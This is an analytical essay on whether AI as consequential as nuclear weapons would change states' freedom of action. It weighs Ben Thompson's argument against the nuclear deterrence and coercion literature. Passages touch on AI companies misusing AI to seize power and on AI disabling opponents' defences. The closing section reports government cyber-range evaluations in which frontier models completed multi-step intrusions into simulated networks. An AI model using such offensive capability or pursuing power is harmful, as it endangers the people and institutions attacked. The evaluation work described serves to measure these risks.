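# Whether AI as consequential as nuclear weapons would change the power of states and the freedom of action of governments

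## What does the argument claim, and what ideas does it rest on?

The comparison between artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons is partly an argument about power between states. Nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to use force against a government that has them. Several writers on AI argue that general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of mental work instead of one narrow task, could come to have a similar effect. If they are right, governments that control the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, would be able to do more without interference, and governments without them would have to accept more interference. The argument also concerns countries that rely on another country's AI and the few private companies that build the systems.

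Ben Thompson, an analyst who mostly writes about technology companies' strategy, stated the argument most plainly in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. The essay appeared on 2 March 2026, and Gruber (2026) quoted its central steps on his weblog the same day. Thompson wrote it in response to a dispute over limits on military use between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

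Thompson started from a comparison made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei was interviewed at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, while the US government was moving to let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He said that such sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

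Amodei repeats the comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He considers chips and the tools for making them the tightest bottleneck on powerful AI. China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expects the decisive systems to arrive within those years, so selling chips to China would give it what it lacks when that matters most. His point is about export policy, and the comparison is loose because a chip is an ingredient, while a warhead is a finished weapon. Thompson asked what would follow if one took the comparison literally. An American company that built something on the level of nuclear weapons would then be a private nuclear power, and the US government would deal with it as one.

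Laid out in steps, the reasoning has three premises:

1. Law binds only as far as someone can enforce it.
2. Some capabilities put their holder beyond forcible enforcement at a price that others would accept.
3. AI may become such a capability.

If the premises hold, those who have the capability gain freedom of action and others lose it. It also follows that a government cannot tolerate a rival having the capability, even if that rival is a company.

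### Law and enforcement

The premise about law is a legal claim, and partly a philosophical one. Thompson argues in Stratechery that treaties and statutes work only where somebody has both the will and the means to enforce them, and that no such body stands above states. In his view, the United Nations can act only when its members agree and supply the forces, and the courts in The Hague have the same limits.

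The argument conflates whether a rule exists with whether anybody obeys it. A speed limit on a road without police is still the law, even if every driver ignores it. Thompson calls international law fake, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that a government nobody can force to obey a rule will break it whenever it gains by doing so. A record of strong governments obeying rules to their own real disadvantage, when no one could make them, would be evidence against even this weaker claim.

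Thompson's account is less absolute when he speaks than when he writes. In an interview with the technology talk show TBPN, he said that laws depend on the agreement of the people under them, and that those who can successfully inflict violence have the final say. If laws rest mostly on agreement rather than violence from day to day, a state that nobody can attack still has something to lose by breaking its word, because others may stop trading or cooperating with it.

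### Capabilities that raise the price of force

The claim that some capabilities make their holder safe from attack or coercion generalises from the history of states with and without nuclear weapons. It also rests on the theory of deterrence, which means preventing an action by making those considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. For example, a country might threaten to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons.

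An attacker who hopes to gain G will hold back if p × C is larger than G, where C is the damage the target could do in return and p is the probability that the target is able and willing to do it. Nuclear weapons deter attacks by making C enormous. If the damage would be a thousand times the gain, a probability of retaliation slightly above one in a thousand is enough.

The protection would fail if an attacker could destroy all the weapons in a surprise attack, because p would fall to zero and the size of C would no longer matter. Nuclear states therefore want a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Submarines are the usual example. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on their ballistic-missile submarines being hard to find, according to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper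 from the AI company OpenAI.

A capability that deters attacks on a state may not enable it to compel other states to meet its demands. Compellence is the use of threats to make another actor do something, or undo something it has done. The Department of War attempted it when it threatened to drop Anthropic as a supplier unless the company removed two restrictions on the use of its models, and Anthropic refused. Thompson describes the power of states as the ability to project force and coerce others, which covers both deterrence and compellence, but his premise about nuclear weapons supports only deterrence.

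Freedom of action here means the range of things a government can do without another actor being able to stop it or being willing to accept the consequences of punishing it. Thompson measures it by the options other states lose. In his example, the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. At one point in the Stratechery essay he writes that nuclear weapons make military action "considerably more complicated", and a few paragraphs later that they rule it out. The milder wording is easier to defend, and it fits the definition, because the consequences of an attack can be severe without always being unacceptable. Two kinds of case would weaken the premise that nuclear weapons give this protection: attacks on nuclear-armed states by opponents who understood the risk, and states without nuclear weapons that enjoy the same protection for other reasons.

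### AI as such a capability

Applying the argument to AI depends on the premise that AI may become as consequential as nuclear weapons. This premise is partly a technical claim about what AI systems can do and partly a prediction. Thompson concedes that current models obviously do not rival the US military, so he argues from how Amodei himself expects AI to develop.

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. He finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled such a system and no one else had an equivalent. He is less sure how far nuclear deterrence would hold against it, and he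 allows that it might. His essay warns about the stakes but does not demonstrate that AI will reach this level. He also runs a company whose value depends on AI mattering a great deal.

AI also differs from a bomb because it is what economists would call a general-purpose technology, which spreads across most of an economy and improves through further inventions that build on it, as electricity did. Technologies that began outside the arms industry have shifted the balance of power before. Pruet and colleagues mention the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant navigation that let ships work out their longitude. European navies soon threatened countries that had been safe from them. But such a clock shifts power over years, by extending reach and trade, and rivals can buy or copy it, whereas a nuclear arsenal makes attacking its owner more dangerous as soon as it is ready to use.

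For AI to work like a nuclear arsenal, it would probably have to cross a capability threshold, a level of ability at which what an actor can do, or what others can do to it, changes in kind. Pruet and colleagues give an example from military planning. Many operations contain a trap, a move that looks attractive but turns out badly several moves later. If the harm appears only at the sixth move, a planner who can see four moves ahead has no more warning than one who can see three. A planner who can see six moves ahead can avoid the trap and set similar ones that an opponent can't detect. A small improvement that crosses the threshold therefore changes which operations are possible, while a larger one that doesn't cross it may change very little.

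The premise would be less plausible if AI abilities rose smoothly and rivals were never more than a few months behind, if defenders gained as much from the technology as attackers, or if armed forces proved unable to absorb it. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues judged that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were too weak or because nobody had found the right way to use so much output.

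It is also unclear what it means to "hold" AI, because two differences from nuclear weapons make it harder for a single holder to keep the capability to itself. Thompson told TBPN that others can track and intercept the material for a bomb, whereas a trained AI model consists of software and weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A thief who copies the weights has the model, and the original owner still has it too. Thompson also pointed out that the bomb began as a government programme, while AI began in private firms, which have to sell to as many customers as possible to recover their costs and for which the government is one customer among many.

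### From the premises to the conclusions

The conclusion about freedom of action depends on only a few actors having the capability, an assumption Thompson leaves unstated. If every major state acquired it at about the same time, each might deter all the others, and their relative positions could end up much as before.

Freedom of action is also different from strategic autonomy, which is a state's ability to decide and act on its security without needing another state's permission or supplies. Germany gained some strategic autonomy when its chemists invented the Haber-Bosch process, which made the country less dependent on natural saltpetre for explosives. A government that rents its AI from a foreign company might become strong enough to deter its neighbours but lose autonomy, because the company could switch the service off.

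The conclusion about companies is a prediction of how governments will behave. If the capability really puts its holder beyond the reach of force, a government that waits until the company has it will be too late, so the pressure to act comes while the capability is still only expected. Thompson accepts this and sees only two options for the United States. Either Anthropic takes a subordinate position and leaves decisions on use to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. Noah Smith takes a similar view in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, where he describes the dispute as part of an inevitable conflict between the nation-state and the corporation.

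The binary choice seems too narrow, because governments can control a firm by much milder means than destroying it, such as licences, inspections and contracts. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors that could misuse AI to seize power, but adds that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A company with offices, employees and data centres inside a country is also much easier to coerce than a foreign government with missiles. If governments have left comparably dangerous technology in private hands under supervision, and been content with the result, Thompson's prediction is much less convincing.

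Thompson told TBPN that his essay was not meant as a judgement of right and wrong, though many readers thought he was recommending that the government crush Anthropic. He said that by "intolerable" he meant intolerable to those with power, not to himself. He would like the government to respect constitutional principles and Congress to pass a new law on digital surveillance. But the essay was easy to misread because he also states his own preferences in it, for example that the US government and not Amodei should have this kind of power. He also praises the case for democratic control made by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril.

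Thompson's prediction can be tested against what governments do when they face a powerful company. Such evidence cannot settle whether they ought to do it, which is a question about legitimacy and law. A government might well act as Thompson expects and break its own laws in doing so.

### What other authors borrow from the nuclear age

Thompson uses the nuclear comparison only to say who can and cannot be attacked, but researchers use it for many other purposes. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation, and sorted them into four problem areas.

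Some authors look to the early years of the atomic bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy will not protect a lead in AI for long. Others adapt the strategy of deterrence to a world in which rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects. Works on international institutions often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and mostly explain why a similar agency would have difficulty with software. Writers on domestic safety study nuclear power stations and hardly consider bombs, because they want to know how regulators set acceptable levels of risk and who pays after an accident.

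Hatz defends comparing AI with nuclear technology against the common complaint that the two are too different. Hatz argues that the comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems, provides warnings about policies that failed, and makes it possible to discuss bold proposals because statesmen once discussed equally bold ones. These benefits do not require AI to resemble a bomb closely. For example, learning that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software is useful.

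That is a fair defence of the literature, but it does not help Thompson much, because his argument requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons in one respect. AI must worsen the consequences for anyone who uses force against its holder. Differences between AI and nuclear weapons therefore do not refute him unless they affect those consequences. The lead of private firms has little bearing on them, but the fact that others can copy a model cheaply matters a good deal, since a capability that everyone soon has gives no holder special protection. The survey cannot show how many scholars accept a likeness of this kind, because Hatz chose works that already used nuclear history or theory to make recommendations. Even within this group, scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because they regard AI as a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.

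Opinion on the premise about AI falls into roughly three camps. The first, which includes Amodei and the essays *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, expects a shift on the scale of nuclear weapons. Pruet and colleagues summarise the two essays as examining how a small lead could become a decisive one. The second camp sees AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and bring gradual benefits, because institutions take time to change. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The third camp thinks the analogy with nuclear weapons is misleading. The technology writer M.G. Siegler objects that even people who fear AI accept that it has good uses, and asks what the good use of a nuclear bomb would be. His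 objection doesn't address the claim about the use of force, but it does bear on restraint, because a government that gives up AI loses not only a weapon but also whatever the technology would have done for its hospitals and industry.

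## How much freedom of action have nuclear weapons given states?

Governments' experience since 1945 supports a narrower claim than Thompson's. Nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to try to conquer a state that has them, but they have rarely helped that state get its way with others and have not kept it safe from smaller attacks.

### Why a secure second strike protects a state

Most scholars start from the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that nuclear weapons changed international politics by making major war between their owners pointless. As early as 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of the American military had so far been to win wars and must from now on be "to avert them", a line that the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes in an essay on superintelligence. Thomas Schelling, Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis developed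 the theory over the following decades.

An army that had beaten its enemy could always massacre the population, and Schelling remarked that an ice pick would be enough for that. A government with nuclear weapons can destroy the enemy's cities within hours, even while losing the war. An invader who wins every battle may still lose its own capital, so if a state's nuclear forces can survive an attack, no territory is worth the retaliation that taking it would bring.

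Bell (2021), in *Nuclear Reactions*, summarises the theorists' view that a state with a secure second strike has less need of buffer territory, can tolerate losing allies and need not match its rivals' conventional forces. They therefore expected such a state to become calmer and compete less.

The same reasoning explains why nuclear weapons do not let a state dictate to others. The probability of retaliation, p, depends on what is at stake for the state making the threat, because using the weapons would seriously harm that state too. A nuclear-armed enemy would strike back, and even if the enemy had no nuclear weapons, the state could expect sanctions, isolation and new alliances against it. Others believe the threat when a government is about to be destroyed, because it has little left to lose. When a government wants a border province, it still has a great deal to lose, so p falls close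 to zero, however great the damage would be.

Nuclear weapons are also badly suited to seizing territory. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, point out that states in a crisis often demand cities or territory. A state that can seize a city gives the other side a good reason to hand it over, whereas a nuclear strike might destroy what is in dispute.

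Schelling described a way round the problem, the "threat that leaves something to chance." A government can put its forces on alert or move missiles forward to create a risk that the crisis will escalate to nuclear war, even though nobody would start one on purpose. The side that can bear more of this risk wins. If leaders behave like this, nuclear weapons could be useful for coercion after all.

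Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make a different argument against the theory in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union went on competing for allies, bases and better missiles for forty years because neither could count on its arsenal to keep it safe. A nuclear stalemate is hard to reach and can be lost. A rival with good intelligence and accurate missiles may be able to destroy most of an arsenal before anyone can use it, and new sensors can expose forces that used to be hidden. Governments also do not know exactly how much retaliation is enough to deter a rival. Jervis, by contrast, had explained the same competition as a mistake, and called American nuclear strategy "illogical" because it was an attempt to undo an irreversible situation.

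Both sides accept that a nuclear force certain to survive a first strike deters conquest, but they disagree about how easily a state can build and keep one. No government has yet tried to disarm a nuclear state with a first strike, which suggests that leaders find even the possibility of retaliation intolerable. But if Lieber and Press are right, a state has to keep working to maintain that protection. It is less clear that competing for a bigger arsenal than a rival's brings any further benefit. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, a statistical test of this school's claims, finds that nuclear-armed states are no less likely to start a crisis with an opponent whose arsenal is superior to theirs.

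### What states do once they have the bomb

Mark Bell, a political scientist, thinks new nuclear states use their extra safety to pursue whatever they already wanted, whereas the theory implies that they should settle down. *Beyond Emboldenment* (2015) distinguishes six kinds of behaviour that nuclear weapons can make easier or less risky, and Bell built his own theory on them in his later book.

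| Behaviour | What Bell means by it | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Pursuing existing goals or disputes more belligerently | Pakistan against India over Kashmir |
| Expansion | Widening a state's goals, including new allies or new enemies | The United States after 1945 |
| Independence | Acting in ways that an ally opposes or does not support | France leaving NATO's command structure |
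| Bolstering | Strengthening an existing ally or alliance | China giving Pakistan enriched uranium and a bomb design |
| Steadfastness | Backing down less, and being readier to fight for the status quo | Pakistan in its crises with India in the 1980s |
| Compromise | Accepting less in existing disputes | No clear case |

Bell expects a state's choice among these to depend on its situation. A state at war or under serious threat will use the bomb to strengthen its position against that enemy. A safer state that depends on a stronger ally will use it to become more independent. A rising power will expand, and a declining one will try to hold on to what it has.

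Britain in the 1950s was safe, declining and dependent on the United States, so Bell predicts that nuclear weapons would lead it to independence, bolstering and steadfastness. He dates the change to 1955 rather than to the first British test in 1952, because only the new Valiant bombers could carry a bomb as far as the Soviet Union. He compares how British governments handled crises in the Middle East before and after 1955 in his chapter on Britain, *Independence and Status*.

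In 1951 Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, whose refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. By September British forces could have begun seizing Abadan Island within twelve hours of an order. The United States objected, and the cabinet concluded that it "could not afford to break with the United States" over such an issue. Britain gave way to American wishes again in 1954, when it agreed to leave its bases on the Suez Canal. When Saudi troops occupied the Buraimi Oasis in south-eastern Arabia in 1952, Britain had the means to expel them, but at American urging it accepted a standstill and then arbitration.

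In October 1955 British forces expelled the Saudis from Buraimi. Britain had not consulted the United States, and told it only after Prime Minister Anthony Eden had announced the operation in Parliament. A year later Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal, although President Eisenhower had warned Eden against using force. Britain also intervened in Oman in 1957 without American backing, and sent troops to Jordan in 1958 after the United States had declined to send any.

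Buraimi is the most useful of these cases, because the place, the opponent and the American position were the same before and after 1955. Comparing Abadan with Suez is less useful, because Iran bordered the Soviet Union, which had a treaty right to intervene there. This gave the Americans a reason for caution in 1951 that did not apply to Egypt.

Bell acknowledges that the evidence from the crises is correlational. Britain's policy could also have become bolder because Eden replaced Churchill in 1955. Bell answers that Eden, as foreign secretary, had designed much of the earlier, cautious policy and agreed with Churchill on most foreign questions. He also finds some signs that officials had nuclear weapons in mind. Before Suez, the foreign secretary told the Americans that Britain knew it might be starting something that could lead to atomic war. When the Soviet premier sent a threatening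 letter during the fighting, the French, who had no bomb, took it seriously, while British intelligence judged it a bluff.

He has much better evidence on alliances, because officials wrote down their reasons. Britain planned to cut its troops in Malaya from 20,000 to 11,000, and reassured the Australian prime minister by promising three squadrons of nuclear-capable bombers if a major threat appeared. By April 1958 NATO had agreed to let Britain withdraw 31,500 men, leaving about 63,000. Nuclear weapons let Britain do without soldiers it could no longer afford, which is a kind of freedom, though a more mundane one than Thompson has in mind.

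Two critics read the crises differently. Cohen, replying to Bell in *The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons*, sees what Bell calls steadfastness as limited aggression. The objection has some force, since Egyptians would hardly have seen an invasion of the canal zone as a defence of the status quo. Kettle's study of the Jordan operation, *Learning to pull the strings after Suez*, rejects the view that Britain was obedient to Washington, but also finds that London had learned it could no longer intervene in the Middle East without American support. On that reading, the operation owed more to Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's skilful handling of the Americans than to British independence.

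Suez also shows that the bomb could not protect Britain from American economic pressure. The United States demanded complete withdrawal and put pressure on sterling, on Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund and on its oil supplies. Macmillan, then chancellor, begged the American ambassador for economic help as a "fig leaf to cover our nakedness". Eisenhower refused until the troops left. In early December Britain announced that they would leave, and Eden soon lost office. Bell replies that his theory concerns what Britain dared to try, and that a humiliating end does not change that. This is a fair defence of the theory, but Britain did not have freedom of action at Suez, since its own ally stopped it within weeks without threatening force.

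### Do nuclear states win more of what they demand?

A handful of British crises is too few to support general conclusions about coercion, so political scientists have counted outcomes across many cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann use 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. Because some demands came from several states together, the episodes include 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

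By this measure, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other challengers 32 per cent. Nuclear-armed challengers facing a target without nuclear weapons succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for all other challengers. Sechser and Fuhrmann then controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and the history between the two states. The predicted success rate was 29 per cent for a nuclear challenger and 41 per cent for a non-nuclear one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result was the same when they used the number of warheads a state had instead of whether it had any.

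Sechser and Fuhrmann found no advantage for nuclear states in making threats. The raw figures suggest that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but nuclear states had only ten successes, too few to be confident of that. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found little sign of the brinkmanship that Schelling described. Nuclear challengers backed their threats with a show of force 78 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for other challengers.

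Nuclear-armed states have sometimes failed to coerce states that had no nuclear weapons. North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* and its crew in 1968, and Iranian revolutionaries took the staff of the US embassy hostage in 1979. American threats failed to free the captives in either case, although each country could have released them without much harm to its security. Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons.

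Matthew Kroenig reaches a different result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which looks only at crises between nuclear-armed states. In his data, the state with more weapons wins more often. He argues that a government expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war will run more risk of one, and will therefore outlast its opponent. A later version, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that states with more weapons are over ten times more likely than those with fewer to achieve their basic goals.

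His sample is small. According to South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, it has 52 observations from 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, four of them from South Asia. *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins et al.), a re-examination of the study, counts 26 disputes between pairs of states. Each dispute therefore appears twice, once from either side, and one side's victory is rarely independent of the other's defeat. With so few separate events, recoding a few crises could change the "ten times" result a lot, so it should be treated with caution.

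Much of the disagreement is about what counts as winning. Kroenig draws on the International Crisis Behavior project, a dataset of crises since the First World War. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that roughly 85 per cent of its cases contain no coercive threat. The dataset lists the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although neither had demanded anything of the other. It also counts wars won after a threat had failed as victories, such as the 1991 war over Kuwait. Kroenig, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, defends the dataset as widely used and accepted. That is true, but it was built to study crises, and a nuclear state can win a crisis by keeping what it already had.

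The two findings can both be correct, because superiority might help a state hold its ground against another nuclear power without helping it extract concessions from anyone. But even its value in holding ground is in doubt. In an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Kroenig's book, Charles Glaser objected that counting who would lose more cities means little once both countries face destruction. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further and accuses believers in superiority of cherry-picking their historical evidence. The paper opposes building forces that could fight and win a nuclear war and reads as advocacy, but Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures give it support.

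### The threats and attacks that never happened

All these studies count threats that governments made and crises that broke out. So if a state is so feared that others give in beforehand or never dare to challenge it, its greatest successes do not appear in the data.

States' demands also change with their power. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives an invented example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. Both groups succeed half the time, yet the strong states get 45 per cent on average and the weak states 15 per cent.

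A state with a more useful weapon may demand more without succeeding more often. Suppose a challenger knows only that the most its target would concede lies between nothing and a maximum m, with every amount equally likely, and that it gets nothing if the target refuses. A demand of size d then succeeds with probability 1 − d/m, so the average gain is d(1 − d/m). The best demand is m/2, which succeeds half the time whatever m is. If nuclear weapons doubled m, their owner would gain twice as much on average, but its success rate would stay at 50 per cent. Real leaders do not calculate like this, but if they did, we would expect a flat success rate even with a very useful weapon.

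Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states pick harder fights, and found that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 per cent of other states' demands. Their results held when they counted partial compliance as success, and when they modelled together whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works. But sorting demands by subject cannot distinguish a demand for a province from a demand for a village, so nuclear states may still be asking for more. Kyle Beardsley raised a deeper version of this objection in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, arguing that nuclear states are not a fair sample because ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build the bomb. He also doubted some of the coding, since the choice of "challenger" in the Cuban missile crisis is partly arbitrary.

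More recent work tries to identify which cases are missing from the data. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) find that the state with the larger arsenal tends to win when the two arsenals are similar in size, but has no advantage when they are very unequal. They argue that a much weaker state concedes before a crisis begins, unless conceding would threaten its existence, so the weak states that appear in the data are those desperate enough to take enormous risks. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on early concessions that nobody has counted.

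Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, distinguish crises that the target saw coming from demands that surprised it. A target that saw a crisis coming and did not back out is probably about as committed as the challenger, so the nuclear balance does little to predict who will win. A target surprised by a demand has not yet taken the challenger's nuclear advantage into account, so a large advantage should help the challenger. Downes and Glaser find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30 per cent of the time. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, published in June 2026, they argue that both camps in the older debate neglected how targets select themselves into crises.

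The statistics therefore cannot prove that nuclear weapons give states no bargaining power, but they do show that a government cannot count on that power, even against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and little at stake. The evidence on deterrence has the same gap, because abandoned plans for an attack usually go unrecorded. Nobody has conquered a nuclear-armed state, but since 1945 the conquest of whole countries has been rare even among states without nuclear weapons.

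### Iran and North Korea

Thompson's own evidence in Stratechery is a single comparison, between Iran and North Korea. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a much wider campaign at the end of February 2026. It has not bombed North Korea, which tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Both governments are hostile to the United States and both wanted the bomb, but they differ in other ways that affect the comparison.

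North Korea was hard to attack long before it had nuclear weapons. Seoul lies about fifty kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and a 1961 treaty commits China to defend North Korea. The United States did not bomb North Korea when it captured the US Navy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or when it shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, killing all 31 people on board. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered striking the reactor at Yongbyon but decided to negotiate, partly because of the likely losses in a new Korean war. US intelligence already suspected by then that North Korea might have enough plutonium for a bomb or two, so 1994 is an ambiguous case, unlike 1968 and 1969.

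American restraint after 2006 therefore looks much like American restraint before it, which gives little reason to credit the bomb. The bomb may still have prevented an attack later. North Korea's missile tests in 2017, which suggested that it could reach American cities, were a much graver provocation than capturing a ship, and they might have led to an attack on a government without nuclear weapons. The bomb would also matter more if North Korea's conventional deterrent weakened, for instance because the United States and South Korea learned to destroy its artillery quickly.

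Iran had no treaty ally obliged to fight for it and no city like Seoul within artillery range, but it did have missiles and armed partners in the region, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon. For 46 years after the 1979 revolution, the United States did not bomb the Iranian mainland, even though Iran had no nuclear weapon. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah and Iran's air defences in 2024, the year before the attacks, so Iran's fortunes changed along with its conventional protection. Thompson also notes that Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons was one of the arguments for attacking it. This part of the comparison does fit his view, because trying to get the bomb can provoke an attack that having it would prevent.

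The bomb probably explains a modest part of why the United States leaves North Korea alone. North Korea's artillery and its alliance with China explain most of that restraint before 2006. Nuclear weapons may have had a clearer effect on North Korea's relations with China. Bell cites the Asia specialist Jonathan Pollack, who argues that North Korea's leaders wanted to answer to no outside power and believe their weapons inhibit China. On this view, the bomb has given North Korea freedom from China at least as much as safety from the United States.

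### Nuclear states under attack

Several governments have attacked nuclear states knowing the danger. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, when foreign governments widely believed that it had nuclear weapons. Both aimed at territory that Israel had occupied in 1967. The Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal and at first stayed close to it, where its anti-aircraft missiles could protect it. Historians disagree about how much Israel's nuclear weapons contributed to this restraint, since the army had good conventional reasons not to advance into open desert.

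Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, took the Falklands in April 1982 even though Britain had submarines armed with them. The junta assumed that Britain would not fight for remote islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, let alone use a nuclear weapon over them. Britain did fight, and it won the islands back in June with ships, aircraft and infantry, without using a nuclear weapon.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. According to Bell, the Pakistani army, which controlled the nuclear programme, planned the operation believing that India would not dare respond. India responded with artillery, infantry and air strikes, but its government ordered its forces not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew under military pressure from India and diplomatic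 pressure from the United States. Nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to start the fight and probably limited how India fought it, but they did not enable Pakistan to keep the heights.

Ukraine's invasion of the Kursk region in August 2024 is the most striking case, because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world. Ukrainian troops took hundreds of square kilometres of undisputed Russian territory and held part of it for more than seven months. Russia drove them out with conventional forces and North Korean help. Its leaders had hinted at using nuclear weapons since the start of the war, but they did not use them over Kursk, and the threats had not made Ukraine surrender.

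These attacks disprove the claim that nobody attacks a nuclear state. None of the attackers was trying to destroy the state it fought, which fits the logic of deterrence but is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Argentina could not have invaded Britain, and Ukraine could not have marched on Moscow, even if their opponents had had no nuclear weapons. Better evidence comes from governments that could have done more and held back. In 1999 India had a larger army than Pakistan but did not cross the Line of Control, even though Pakistani forces had. NATO countries have armed Ukraine since 2022 but have not sent their forces to fight Russia, and President Biden publicly gave the danger of a third world war as his reason.

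Attackers have evidently learned to keep their aims below the level at which a nuclear response becomes credible. According to deterrence theory, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation should have stopped them, so they must have thought the chance was practically zero. But nobody has told them exactly where that level is, so each of these wars was partly a gamble that they would stay below it.

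### Which freedoms the weapons bought

Nuclear weapons have most plausibly given states the freedom to survive and to refuse demands that would end the regime or the state. This holds only while some of the weapons would survive an attack, which new technology could make less certain. Nuclear weapons have also made outside powers reluctant to join a war against a state that has them. That gives a nuclear state more room to fight a weaker neighbour, as Russia has done in Ukraine, but does not assure it of victory. They also let Britain meet its alliance commitments with fewer soldiers, and probably made its government readier to act without asking its ally.

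Nuclear weapons have not given states the power to make others obey or to keep what they have seized. They have not made states immune to limited attacks, especially on distant or disputed territory. They do not protect a state from pressure by an ally that controls money or oil, because such an ally does not need to use force. They also could not hold a state together from within. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991.

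## What would AI have to do to matter as much as nuclear weapons?

Since 1945 nuclear weapons have protected their owners from conquest but have done little to make other states obey. AI could be much more useful than a bomb without protecting anyone from conquest, and it could shift power between states in ways that a bomb can't. The claim that AI will matter "as much as nuclear weapons" is therefore too vague to test until its supporters say which effect of the weapons they mean. They usually mean one of four effects.

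| Effect | What AI would have to do | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction on a vast scale | Let its holder kill millions of people or wreck a national economy, by a means the victim cannot stop | An attack, or a demonstration that the target's own experts accept as genuine |
| Making invasion too costly | Give its holder a way to retaliate or resist that still works after the attacker has struck first | Governments dropping plans against a state they used to think they could beat |
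| Disabling an opponent's defences | Shut down many separate military systems at a chosen moment, for long enough that armed forces can exploit it | Sudden failures in several networks at once, and very little before that |
| Speeding up the invention of weapons | Shorten the whole path from an idea to a weapon in service | New weapons years before rivals expected them |

In the deterrence formula, the ability to cause vast destruction raises C, the damage a target could do in return. To deter invasion, a state also needs p, the probability of retaliation, to stay high after a surprise attack. Disabling an opponent's defences lowers the probability that the opponent can retaliate, but the state that does this could remain as easy to attack as before. Faster invention changes none of these quantities at first but could eventually change all of them. Thompson's argument depends on AI deterring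 invasion, which has the least evidence of these effects.

### Disabling an opponent's defences

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well frontier models can attack "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

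AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing secret commercial research. The model has to gain administrator control of the research systems. The network had stronger security than The Last Ones, and the designers planted no route into it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the designers had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

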